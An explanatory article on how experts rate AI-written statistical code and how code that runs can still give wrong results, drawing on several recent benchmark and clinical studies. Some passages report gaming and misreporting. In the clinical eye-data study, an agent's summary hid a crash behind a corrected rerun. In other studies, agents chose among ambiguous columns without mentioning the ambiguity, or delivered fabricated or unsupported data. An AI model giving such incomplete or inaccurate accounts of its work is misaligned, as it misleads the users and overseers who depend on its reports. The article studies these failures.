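# Expert ratings of AI-generated statistical code: measuring agreement between raters and catching code that runs but gives wrong results

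## Statistical code, the ways it fails, and what raters are asked

In an expert rating study of AI-generated statistical code, researchers give a language model a data analysis task, collect the program it writes in SAS, R or Python, and ask people who know statistics to score it on a form. They then report the scores, usually with a measure of how closely the raters agreed. Radiologists, psychologists and examiners have long run similar studies on images, patients and essays. Code poses its own difficulty because a program can run to the end, look professional and print a plausible number that is wrong. This fault is usually called a silent error.

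### A program and its three products

A statistical program follows a set of instructions to summarise a dataset or fit a model to it, and returns estimates. The dataset is normally a table with one row per person or object and one column per variable. SAS is a commercial statistics package, common in finance and the pharmaceutical industry, sold by a company of the same name. Most analysis in SAS uses ready-made procedures, called PROCs. The program below, adapted from UCLA's *proc logistic*, relates students' chances of a high writing score to their sex and their reading and science marks.

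```
data scores;
   set hsb2;
   honcomp = (write >= 60);
run;

proc logistic data=scores;
   model honcomp(event='1') = female read science;
run;
```

The first block creates a column, honcomp, that holds 1 for students who scored 60 or more in writing and 0 for everyone else. The second block fits a logistic regression, the standard model for an outcome with two possible values.

A run leaves three things to inspect: the code; the log, where SAS writes notes, warnings and error messages; and the printed tables of results. In UCLA's run, the tables show 200 students, 53 of them with high writing scores, and an odds ratio of 4.404 for female students, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.832 to 10.584. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The odds of a high writing score were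 therefore more than four times as high for female students as for male students with the same reading and science marks.

The problems a rater can find depend on what the rater sees. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) had some raters read the code, others only the log, and others the log and the printed output.

### Three kinds of failure

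A program that stops with an error is the easiest failure to deal with. The log contains an error message and the tables are missing, so nobody can mistake the result for an answer. The causes are often small. Raters in the study by Song and colleagues found wrong dataset and variable names, missing operators, references to nonexistent columns, and the keyword "residuals" where SAS requires "residual".

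A program can also run to the end and compute the wrong thing. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent's code joined the two tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other. The code produced a tidy table of 25 rows and no error message.

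Other programs calculate correctly but use the wrong quantity. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gives examples from Eurostat data in which a program uses the total population when the question was about the labour force, or nominal GDP when it was about real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. Each figure is a real statistic, and anyone who recomputed it from the same column would get the same value. Statisticians have sometimes called giving the right answer to the wrong question an error of the third kind.

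Wrong computations and wrong quantities are both silent errors, and they are common enough that Necula and Yan's group each designed experiments to count them. Recomputing the figure by the same method exposes a wrong computation. It doesn't expose a wrong quantity, which someone has to find by comparing what was computed with the original question. Necula makes a similar distinction between syntactic validity, operational success and statistical validity, and a clean run is evidence for only the first two.

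### One silent error, worked through

A default setting in SAS shows how little it takes. Suppose a study follows 100 people who were near a chemical leak, of whom 50 fall ill, and 150 people who were not, of whom 50 also fall ill. The odds of illness are 50/50 = 1 in the exposed group and 50/100 = 0.5 in the unexposed group, so the odds ratio is 2.0. The dataset has a column Y, with 1 for ill and 0 for well, and a column Exposure, with 1 for exposed and 0 for unexposed. A language model writes this:

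```
proc logistic data=study;
   model Y = Exposure;
run;
```

SAS prints an odds ratio of 0.5.

The explanation is in SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*. PROC LOGISTIC sorts the values of the outcome and, unless the programmer intervenes, models the probability of the lowest one. With an outcome coded 0 and 1, the lowest is 0, so the program above estimates the odds of staying well. Those odds are 1 among the exposed and 2 among the unexposed, and their ratio is 0.5. In general, if p is the probability of the event,

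log(p / (1 − p)) = −log((1 − p) / p),

so modelling the non-event changes the sign of every coefficient. Here the coefficient for Exposure should be log 2, or 0.693, and comes out as −0.693. SAS exponentiates the coefficient to get the odds ratio, and a change of sign before that step becomes a reciprocal after it.

The rest of the results table does not reveal the reversal. UCLA's *why are my logistic results reversed* prints both versions of a regression predicting whether students are in an honours class. The odds ratio for sex is 3.479 in the reversed version and 0.287 in the corrected one, but the standard error (0.4660), the test statistic (7.1562) and the p-value (0.0075) are the same in both. The reversal was noticeable because higher reading and mathematics scores appeared to make a place in an honours class less likely, which contradicts common sense. An analyst studying a new drug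 or an unfamiliar exposure may have no such expectation to check the results against.

SAS does report which outcome it models. In UCLA's reversed run, the log contains a note that the procedure "is modeling the probability that honor=0", and current printed output has a similar line under the table of outcome counts. But SAS labels the log message a note, not a warning or an error, so a rater whose form covers only errors and warnings in the log will pass the program. If raters see only the code, they need to know the default to notice the reversal.

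The repair is one option, which names the event:

```
   model Y(event='1') = Exposure;
```

SAS documents three other ways to model the event: name the non-event with `ref='0'`, reverse the sort order with `descending`, or label the values so that the event sorts first. The default is fragile because it depends on the alphabetical order of the labels. The procedure models the event when the labels are "event" and "nonevent", because e comes before n, but it models "No" when they are "Yes" and "No". The newer edition of SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* keeps the same default, and in a tutorial for new users SAS (2026) warned that leaving the option out "can and will come back to cause problems". The tutorial names the event every time, even where the default would have picked the right one.

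An odds ratio can also be reversed on the predictor side of the model. On a SAS user forum, mj8000 had correctly specified the event as pain after one year, but reported that SAS was comparing patients without cancer to patients with it, the opposite of the comparison wanted. After some discussion, mj8000 suspected that the whole analysis was backwards and proposed switching the event, which would have inverted every odds ratio in the model, not just the one for cancer.

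Whether the odds ratio of 0.5 is wrong depends partly on how it is labelled. It is correct for staying well, but if someone reports it as the effect of exposure on illness, a harmful exposure appears protective.

### Why people rate code at all

An automatic test would catch the reversed odds ratio if the tester already knew that the answer was 2.0. Researchers who build a benchmark can write a reference solution in advance, meaning code or numbers that people have checked. In ordinary work, the analyst wants a program because nobody knows the answer yet.

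Tests can be wrong as well. Necula first ran the Eurostat benchmark with instructions that omitted two formatting requirements. Programs labelled a country's entry in a ranking "geo", which the instructions allowed, but the scoring code accepted only "code". Answers with the right dataset, order and figures therefore scored as failures, although a person reading them would have seen that they were correct. In one condition, the measured accuracy was 23.4 percentage points too low as a result.

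Some tasks have more than one defensible answer. PROC LOGISTIC, like many SAS procedures, drops every row that has a missing value in any variable in the model. Another program might estimate the missing values and keep the rows, which would give a somewhat different odds ratio. Which choice is better depends on why the values are missing. A test that accepts only one number has to fail one of the two programs, but a statistician can judge whether each choice suits the data.

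Readability is even harder to automate. Software can count lines or nested loops, but no agreed measure captures whether a colleague could follow the program and change it safely. Measuring a program's resemblance to a good one doesn't help much either. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found that BLEU, a score based on word sequences shared with a reference text, correlates poorly with whether code works. This is plausible given the chemical-leak example, where the program that prints 0.5 and the one that prints 2.0 differ by one short option.

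For these reasons Song's group argue that human evaluation can serve as the gold standard for statistical code. "Gold standard" is a strong term, since they concede that evaluators may interpret the questions and the scale differently, that the criteria may miss some aspects of correctness, and that the work took more than ten faculty members and doctoral candidates hundreds of hours.

### What the raters fill in, and what their agreement means

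A rater is a person who scores programs. The rating form consists of items, which are single questions or statements that the rater scores separately. Each item has a scale, the set of scores a rater may give. For example, one of the ten items used by Song and colleagues states that the output contains the necessary and correct results, and its scale runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The meaning of "item" varies between fields. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) uses it for the thing under review, which in a study of code would be the program.

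*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, although the concepts differ. Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is how well a measurement tells the rated objects apart, and statisticians express it as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between those objects. Validity is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure, which for the item above is whether the analysis is right.

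Suppose three raters apply that item to four programs written for the chemical-leak study.

| Program | What it prints | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Is the odds ratio right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, with a confidence interval | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 0.5, with a confidence interval (no event named) | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| C | An odds ratio for age instead of exposure | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
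| D | 2.0, without a confidence interval | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Each program got the same score from all three raters, so agreement is perfect. Reliability is also perfect, because all the variation in the twelve scores is between programs. Yet Program B got top marks for a result that points in the wrong direction. All three raters saw the right procedure, dataset and variables, but none of them remembered the default.

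Two small changes to the table show how agreement and reliability can differ. If Rater 3 were one point stricter, with scores of 4, 4, 1 and 3, that rater would never match the other two exactly, but all three would still put the programs in the same order. If the study contained only Programs A and B, every score would be 5, so the raters would agree completely but their scores would not distinguish between the programs. With either change, each rater still gives Program B the same score as Program A.

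Something similar happens in real rating studies. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, three experts scored chatbot answers about a childhood blood disorder and gave identical ratings in six domains, including medical accuracy, which produced reliability coefficients of 1.000. The paper notes that the scores clustered near the top of the scale and cautions against taking the coefficients as proof that the form was a validated instrument. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how supervisors score nurses, discusses a similar pattern in which independent raters' scores converged but clustered at the lenient end, so their agreement may have reflected a shared bias.

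Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, distinguishes content validity, whether an evaluation covers everything it is meant to measure, from criterion validity, whether its scores track an outside standard. A rating form with no item on the direction of an effect has weak content validity, however carefully people fill it in. Checking criterion validity requires a reference standard, which Geijer and colleagues note is often missing in studies of image quality. For statistical code, one is often available. In the chemical-leak study, the four counts are enough to work out 2.0 by hand, and a rater who had done so would not have given Program B a 5.

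## How often code runs and gives a wrong result

In 2026, several research groups tried to count silent errors, and their headline figures range from about 15% to 70%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of denominator, which can be the programs that ran, the runs that failed, or all the tasks attempted. The groups also differ on what counts as wrong.

### More information and more attempts

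For the Eurostat benchmark, Necula set the correct answers in advance from copies of the data saved on 31 August 2026. The 30 questions cover seven datasets and ask for figures such as the gap between female and male unemployment, or household consumption as a share of GDP. Each question names its dataset, so the model didn't have to search for one. Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's language model, wrote a Python program for each question under each of four conditions. Necula ran the full set three times, for a total of 360 runs.

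In the first condition, the prompt contained only the question and the required output format. The second added a metadata card, a short description of the dataset's codes and units. The other two conditions kept the card and allowed up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, one gave the model the error messages, and the other repeated the original request without mentioning the failure.

An answer was exactly correct if it passed six checks. The program had to run and return output in the required format. It also had to use the right dataset, the right filters (the codes that pick out a country, year or age group) and the right shape of result (a single number, a series or a ranking). The values had to fall within a set tolerance of the known answer, and the unit had to be right. Necula counted a silent error when a program passed the first check but failed any of the others, so even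 a correct series with the wrong unit was a silent error.

| Condition | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, one attempt | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 46 of 71 (64.8%) |
| With metadata, one attempt | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 (51.1%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |
| With metadata, retries with error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |
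| With metadata, retries without error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 18 of 87 (20.7%) |

Metadata nearly doubled the number of correct answers, while the number of programs that ran fell by two. Comparing the first two conditions on executability alone would have missed this improvement. Metadata mainly helped with filters, where wrong choices fell from 39 to 4. Necula classified each wrong program by the first component it failed, so other faults became more prominent once the filters were right. The 21 silent errors that remained after retries with error messages were nine wrong shapes, six wrong units, four wrong values and two wrong filters.

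Retries raised the execution rate to close to 100%, but about one answer in five was still wrong because the system retried only if a safety scan of the code, the run itself or the format check failed. A program that fetched the unemployment rate for the wrong age group would pass all three and be accepted.

When retries included error messages, 20 of the 90 runs needed another attempt. All 20 eventually ran, but only 14 gave the exact answer, so six visible failures became silent errors. The other 15 silent errors came from programs that ran on the first attempt. When retries did not include error messages, first attempts also produced 15 silent errors, and retrying added three more.

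The retries themselves did not bring the silent-error rate down from 33.3%. Among programs that ran at the first attempt, the rate was already 15 in 70 in one retry condition and 15 in 74 in the other, even though the model had started from the same prompt as in the one-attempt condition with metadata. The most likely reason is random variation between batches of runs. The retries did produce more usable programs, and most of those were correct. But this gain was partly due to the test environment, because the safety scan had rejected 15 of the 21 programs that failed to run with metadata and one attempt for importing Python's sys module.

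The error messages made no measurable difference. Both retry conditions ended with 69 exact answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. A message about malformed output doesn't help a model correct an error such as choosing the wrong age group.

The scoring can affect these figures as much as the model does. In the earlier run of the benchmark, which had incomplete formatting instructions, exact correctness for retries with error messages was 53.3% instead of 76.7%. The question-only condition lost only 2.2 points, probably because most of its answers were wrong for other reasons. Necula then rescored the old answers with a rule that accepted any label for the entries in a ranking, which raised the 53.3% to 74.4% without changing any programs. Rescoring also made the advantage of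 retries over metadata alone statistically significant (adjusted p fell from 0.2153 to 0.0237). A rating form can distort results in a similar way if it deducts marks for something that nobody asked the model to provide.

### The denominator and the definition

Yan and colleagues ran DS-STAR, an AI agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results, on 1,054 tasks from three data analysis benchmarks and audited the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of those runs, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any problem. These silent errors made up 69.8% of the zero-scored runs, 41.8% of the tasks for which the agent delivered an answer, and 38% of all tasks. The first percentage covers only failed runs, so the other two are closer to what a user would want to know. All three may underestimate silent error, because the audit left out wrong answers that earned partial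 credit.

The audit, which Yan's group carried out while testing a set of runtime checks, sorted the silent errors into five categories:

- wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong source or the wrong subset of rows;
- wrong transformation of the data;
- wrong calculation;
- wrong output;
- fabricated or unsupported data.

Scope and selection errors affected 17.6% of delivered tasks and transformation errors 12.4%, which leaves 11.8% for the other three categories together. Joins between tables are a typical hazard. Besides the ranking table that grew to 25 rows, the paper describes an agent that lost a whole year of data in an inner join, which keeps only the rows with a match in both tables. Selection errors were also the most common kind in the Eurostat results, where 39 of the 46 silent errors in the question-only condition were wrong filters. A rater with limited time should therefore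 check which rows and variables a program uses before studying its statistical method.

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *CausalVerify*. They had seven models write R programs to estimate causal effects in 100 synthetic datasets. Of the 426 programs that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed verification. Forty of these returned a wrong estimate, and the scorer could not extract an estimate from the other 26.

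An estimate passed if it lay within 50% of the reference value, which is a generous tolerance. If the reference value was 2.0, any estimate from 1.0 to 3.0 passed. With a tolerance of 10%, the share of failures rises to 27.2%. The scoring method made an even larger difference. The first version compared each estimate with the effect that the researchers had built into the simulation, and 56.1% of the programs that ran counted as wrong. But a correct analysis of a finite sample rarely recovers that effect exactly. The share fell to 15.5% after the researchers switched to comparing each estimate with the one a standard method gives on the same data, and then improved how the scorer extracted and matched estimates.

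The average also hides large differences between models. Kimi produced 35 of the 66 failures from only 45 programs that ran. Among the other six models, the combined share was about 8%, and Claude Sonnet's was 2%. A silent-error rate from one model is a poor guide to another's, and the researchers note that two of the models they tested are no longer available.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) made 51 prediction tasks ambiguous on purpose. It renamed the column to predict as val_1 or val_2, gave the other name to a decoy column with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". Five agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks. Guessing would give an error rate near one half, since nothing in the data identified the right column. The more informative result is that the agents never mentioned the ambiguity when they chose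 wrongly. Each built a working prediction model for a column the user might not have meant, where a statistician would be expected to ask which one to predict.

### Errors in one clinical analysis

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study but traced the errors back to the code. Their data came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and covered twelve years of treatment for 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a retinal disease treated with injections into the eye. The team behind an earlier published study had released the data and its R script, which supplied the reference numbers.

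The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 27 times across three interfaces (Chat, Code and Cowork). In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote a statistical analysis plan from a general description of the aims and carried it out. In the last nine, it followed a plan the researchers supplied. One of these failed completely, which left 17 analyses to compare with the reference.

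The first outcome was the time until a patient could read at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart with the treated eye. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes. All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plans, and one Cowork run, included 5,794, which is 184 too few. Wu and colleagues traced the gap in the Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality. A condition such as `x > 0` drops rows where x is exactly 0, while `x >= 0` keeps them. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years across the runs, so the missing eyes could not be detected from the median. When the researchers supplied a plan with explicit eligibility criteria, seven of the eight completed runs got the cohort right.

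Those guided runs had a different fault, which was in the Cox model, a regression that relates each variable to the rate at which an event occurs. In the reference study, this model gave a hazard ratio of 1.434 for initial eyesight, meaning that at any point during follow-up, eyes that had started with five more letters were reaching the 70-letter mark at a 43% higher rate. The supplied plan excluded the number of injections from the model and explained why, but all eight completed runs included it. An eye accumulates injections the longer treatment lasts, so the count is partly a consequence of the disease course the regression is supposed to explain.

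The hazard ratio fell to between 1.219 and 1.264 in four of the eight runs and stayed between 1.430 and 1.436, almost equal to the reference value, in the other four. A rater who compared only the hazard ratios would have passed the second four programs, even though they broke an explicit instruction.

The opposite mistake was also possible. Five of the runs that wrote their own plans reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, which looks like a serious discrepancy. They had measured eyesight per letter instead of per five letters, and hazard ratios multiply, so

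1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436.

The estimate was fine, although a clinician would have to convert it to the customary scale.

One guided Cowork run combined several faults and produced the most flattering result, a concordance of 0.867 against 0.749 in the reference. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of eyes that a model ranks in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The agent had used Python where the reference used R, and had divided each eye's follow-up into too many intervals. Because the data held one row per interval, its table had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which inflated the concordance. The same run had the wrong cohort size, 5,809, and a biased hazard ratio of 1.261. It also reversed the direction of the effect for a second outcome, how long good eyesight lasted. The agent described this reversed result as paradoxical in its written summary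 but reported it anyway.

Good plans did not lead to good code. The most precise plan specified that eyesight should enter the model as a number, in steps of five letters. Its program entered eyesight as categories and crashed, and the written summary reported a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The most detailed plan excluded the injection count, but its program included it and returned a hazard ratio of 1.329. The vaguest plan led to a program with the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are only weak evidence that plan quality and code quality are unrelated in general, but they show that a rater can't infer what a program does from its plan or accompanying explanation.

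The reference analysis had faults, as Fu, who was also first author of the original study, acknowledges. A Cox model assumes that each variable multiplies the rate by the same factor throughout follow-up, and several important variables violated this assumption. The original script also treated two eyes of the same patient as independent, which tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. The agents repeated these omissions. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agents performed them in 17 of 18 runs. A program that reproduces 1.434 therefore reproduces a model with known weaknesses, and a better analysis might have given a different number.

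### The same wrong answer more than once

The clinical study gives little support for looking for silent errors by running the task again to see whether the answer changes. The strict inequality appeared in every Chat and Code run that wrote its own plan, although each run was a separate session. Two of the Code runs were identical on every measure in the results table.

Different models can also make the same mistake. In an early version of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075, where the reference was 1.428. Both had applied a standard R function to a truncated range of the data. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), where AI agents built simulations of factories, 15 of the 30 silent errors were the same mistake. The agents stopped the machines when the operator took a break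 but kept counting the operator as busy, which gave a utilisation of 0.94 instead of 0.88.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that repair software. When an agent submitted a repair on all five attempts at a task and every one failed, the five repairs were much more alike than repairs for unrelated tasks. This is weak evidence, because any two repairs of the same bug probably share some code. The exact matches in the statistical studies are stronger evidence that programs, like raters, can agree because they are wrong in the same way.

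### Where a rater could see the error

These studies let us identify which materials would expose a given error. The table assumes an attentive rater, but even experts who have all the materials can overlook an error.

| Error | Where it is visible | What the rater also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Program stops before finishing | Log | Nothing |
| Two five-row rankings become 25 rows | Output | The expected number of rows |
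| Follow-up split into too many intervals | Row count in the log | The expected row count |
| Reversed effect of initial eyesight | Output | Knowledge of the disease |
| 184 eyes missing | Code, or the cohort size in the output | The eligibility rule, or the correct cohort size |
| Injection count in the regression | Code | The analysis plan |
| Total population used for the labour force | Code | The question and the dataset's codes |
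| Estimate of 5.075 instead of 1.428 | Comparison with a known answer | A reference solution |

Only the first error is evident from the log alone. A log may record that a table has 83,088 rows, but a rater who doesn't know roughly how many to expect can't tell whether that is right. To find several of the other errors, raters need the code together with the task description or plan. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the regression formula, the eligibility rules and the row structure before accepting any estimate. Some of these errors are nearly impossible to find, even for experts, when a study shows raters only the log and the printed tables.

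Zhang and colleagues report that the error in the 5.075 estimate could be seen only by comparing it with the reference. The number was plausible, and the programs used a recognised function for the right kind of design. To catch errors like this, a rating study needs a reference solution or an independent calculation.

However, matching a reference solution does not prove that an analysis is correct. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of 25 tasks based on recent biomedical papers, acknowledges that an incorrect analysis can produce the correct result and that a defensible alternative can fall outside the tolerance. The first problem occurred in the eye data, where four programs included the forbidden variable and still came within 0.004 of the reference hazard ratio.

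*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used a language model to reanalyse 180 published studies. The model recovered an effect size for 169 of them, and 24% of those were within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The other 76% are not necessarily silent errors, because some of the differences may reflect reasonable choices about which variables to use or how to model them.

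## A nine-rater study of AI-written SAS code

Necula, Yan's group and Zhang's group counted silent errors by comparing results with known answers. Song and colleagues, a team of statisticians based mainly at Virginia Tech, used human raters instead. Nine raters gave 18,630 scores to 621 SAS programs written by three language models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B). All three models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how well a current model writes SAS. The method is still useful to study because each group of raters saw different evidence about the same programs, and the groups reached very different verdicts.

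### The tasks and the programs

The researchers gathered 65 datasets from public online sources, on subjects from medicine and engineering to sport, and wrote 207 tasks based on them. The easiest tasks involve producing a sorted table or a boxplot, and the hardest involve survival analysis or mixed models. A student with undergraduate or master's training in statistics should be able to do any of them. Each task includes a description of the data, a problem statement and a reference solution that the researchers had run and checked. The solutions are usually under ten lines long.

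One dataset, called copper, records an amount of warping at different temperatures. The task is a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the mean of an outcome differs between groups. This is the reference solution:

```
proc anova data=copper;
   class temp;
   model warp = temp;
run;
```

The `class` line makes SAS treat each temperature as a separate group. If a language model had used PROC GLM, a more general procedure, and left that line out, SAS would fit a straight line across the temperatures, provided they were stored as numbers. The program would run without errors, but its p-value would test the slope of that line instead of differences between the groups.

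*StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the study's dataset, reports that the researchers sent each task to the models through their programming interfaces and kept only the code from the replies. The study has only one program per model and task, so it cannot show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. The 207 tasks are also not fully independent. At least three use the Copper dataset, and a model that misunderstood its columns could have failed all three. Because the material was public, the models may also have seen some of it in training.

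### Ten items and the rules for zero and full marks

The rating form has ten statements. Raters scored each from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed with it, for a maximum total of 50 points.

| Item | Statement, in brief | Part of the form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data step or procedure and the model structure are correct | Code quality |
| 2 | The dataset names and variables are correct | Code quality |
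| 3 | The model options and output options are correct | Code quality |
| 4 | The code is well organised and easy to follow | Code quality |
| 5 | The code avoids unnecessary repetition | Code quality |
| 6 | The log has no errors about variable or dataset names | Executability |
| 7 | The log has no other errors or warnings | Executability |
| 8 | The output contains the necessary and correct results | Output |
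| 9 | The results are clear, concise and relevant | Output |
| 10 | The output has no duplicate results or padding | Output |

Four rules override the scale:

- If the model wrote no code, items 1 to 5 score zero.
- If the program runs without errors or warnings, it gets all 10 points for executability and raters skip items 6 and 7.
- If an error leaves the program without output, it gets zero for executability. If there is no output but no error either, raters score items 6 and 7 from whatever the log contains.
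- If there is no output, items 8 to 10 score zero.

A program that crashes without printing anything therefore loses 25 points, whatever the cause. It can still earn the other 25, since the code-quality items don't depend on whether it runs. A program with a silent error gets full marks for executability as long as the log is free of warnings. Only item 8 directly measures whether the result is right, and its score also depends on whether the result is complete.

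### What the raters saw

Song's team chose raters with experience in SAS and statistical analysis, trained them together, and split them into three groups of three. Each group scored one part of the form for all 621 programs.

| Raters | Items | Materials listed | Scores per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code raters | 1–5 | Data description, problem, reference solution, the models' programs | 3,105 |
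| Log raters | 6–7 | SAS log | 1,242 |
| Output raters | 8–10 | SAS log and printed output | 1,863 |

In *StatLLM*, Song and colleagues describe the code raters' materials slightly differently, saying they included the "corresponding outputs" of the three models. This most likely means the programs themselves, but if it means printed results, the code raters had more information than the table suggests.

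The output raters' materials have a more serious gap. These raters had to decide whether results were correct, but the paper lists no reference output for them. The researchers had already run every reference solution, so they could easily have provided the correct tables. The paper doesn't list the problem statement either, though the raters could hardly have judged relevance without it. SAS normally copies submitted code into the log, so the output raters could probably read the program, but they had no correct version to compare it with.

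In the faulty copper program, a code rater could notice the missing `class` line by comparing the program with the reference solution. That rater would then mark down item 1 but have no reason to mark down readability or conciseness. A log rater would have to award 10 out of 10. An output rater would see one degree of freedom for temperature, which is wrong if there were more than two temperatures, because a comparison of group means has one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. To spot the error, the rater would have to know how many temperatures there were. The error would have been obvious if the rater had seen the correct table beside the faulty one.

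The team took more care to prevent bias between models. For each task, they shuffled the three answers so that raters wouldn't know which model had written which, although raters may have recognized Llama's answers because they often included several solutions. After the raters submitted their scores, a quality controller for each part of the form reviewed them and resolved inconsistencies. The paper does not report how many scores changed. The changes may have made the scores agree more closely, which could partly explain why the paper found that raters differed very little in severity.

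### From 94% to 52%

Song and colleagues averaged the three raters' scores for each item, then added the averages to get a score for each part of the form.

| Part of the form | Mean | Maximum | Percentage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 23.5 | 25 | 94% | 1.3 |
| Executability | 6.1 | 10 | 61% | 4.4 |
| Output | 7.8 | 15 | 52% | 6.3 |
| Total | 37.4 | 50 | 75% | 11.0 |

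The paper compares the total to a grade of B in a statistical programming course, but few individual programs were of B quality. Executability scores had a mean of 6.1 and a standard deviation of 4.4, close to the maximum of 4.9 that would result if every program had scored either 0 or 10. Most programs therefore either ran or failed badly. The output scores and the totals also have two peaks, as expected when a crash removes half of the available points. The code-quality scores have a single peak near the top of the scale.

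The code raters were experts and had a correct program to compare with, yet they gave nearly full marks to a set of programs of which a large share did not run properly. The contrast is clearest for names. The three models averaged between 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5 for using the correct dataset names and variables, but between 3.1 and 3.3 for producing a log free of errors about names. Some of that gap comes from the scoring rules, because a program that crashed over a missing operator also got zero on the log item for names. But some of the names were wrong, such as "some_coll", which looks like a plausible variable but was not in the dataset, so SAS rejects it immediately.

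The practical lesson is to run a program before asking anyone to read it. It would be going too far to conclude that reading code is only about half as good as checking output. The two percentages measure different things, since two of the five code-quality items concern style, and any program at all gets at least 1 point per item, or 20%. The output score, meanwhile, counts every crash a second time. A rough correction is possible if we treat the 61.2% for executability as the share of programs that ran, and assume that the rest got zero for output. The programs that ran then averaged

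7.753 / 0.612 ≈ 12.7 out of 15,

or about 84%. On this estimate, most of the drop from 94% to 52% is due to crashes, which users would have noticed for themselves.

### Why the averages do not give a silent-error rate

The study's 52% average for output does not measure the share of correct answers, and the gap between it and the 61% average for executability does not measure the share of programs that ran but were wrong. Here are two invented batches of 100 programs that both match these averages.

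| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed, output score 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Ran, correct result | 61 (43 scoring 13, 18 scoring 12) | 26 (all scoring 15) |
| Ran, wrong result | 0 | 35 (all scoring 11) |
| Mean executability score | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Mean output score | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Silent errors among programs that ran | 0% | 57% |

In Batch A, every result is right, but the raters take off two or three points for padding. In Batch B, 35 programs print concise, tidy but wrong results, and get 1 point for correctness and 5 for each of the other two output items. A reader can't distinguish the batches by their averages. Both examples also assume that the raters catch every wrong result. A program with a silent error that they missed would score 15 and look like a success.

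The average for item 8 alone isn't enough to estimate how often code ran but gave wrong results. Across the three models it was about 2.7 out of 5, or roughly 4.4 after the same correction for crashes. Among the programs that ran, an average of 4.4 could mean that 15% got a 1 and the rest got a 5, or that the raters found something small missing from most of them. Estimating the rate would require counting the programs that ran cleanly and checking each result against the reference.

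The raters' comments don't help much either. The paper's summary of the output raters' findings mentions missing details, unnecessary material and, in some cases, a failure to provide the necessary results, but no plausible number that turned out to be wrong. Silent errors may have been rare in such short, standard analyses. Raters without the correct output may also have had little chance of noticing them.

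### Comparing the models

The three models had almost the same total score. GPT-3.5 averaged 37.1 points, GPT-4 scored 0.6 more and Llama 0.1 more, and both 95% confidence intervals for the differences include zero. The models differed more on individual items, whose averages are calculated here from the differences that Song and colleagues report. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from GPT-3.5.

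| Item | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Procedure and model structure | 4.78 | 4.86* | 4.83 |
| 2. Dataset names and variables | 4.68 | 4.76 | 4.82* |
| 3. Model and output options | 4.64 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| 4. Readability | 4.92 | 4.86* | 4.85* |
| 5. Concise code | 4.80 | 4.41* | 3.94* |
| 6. No errors about names | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.23 |
| 7. No other errors or warnings | 2.92 | 3.02 | 2.74 |
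| 8. Necessary and correct output | 2.45 | 2.70 | 2.90* |
| 9. Clear and relevant output | 2.43 | 2.59 | 2.69 |
| 10. No redundant output | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, scored highest for code quality, with a statistically significant lead over each of the others. That lead came entirely from conciseness (item 5). Without that item, the order reverses, with Llama scoring 19.20 out of 20, GPT-4 19.17 and GPT-3.5 19.02. Those gaps are tiny, but anyone who took "code quality" to mean correctness would have chosen the wrong model.

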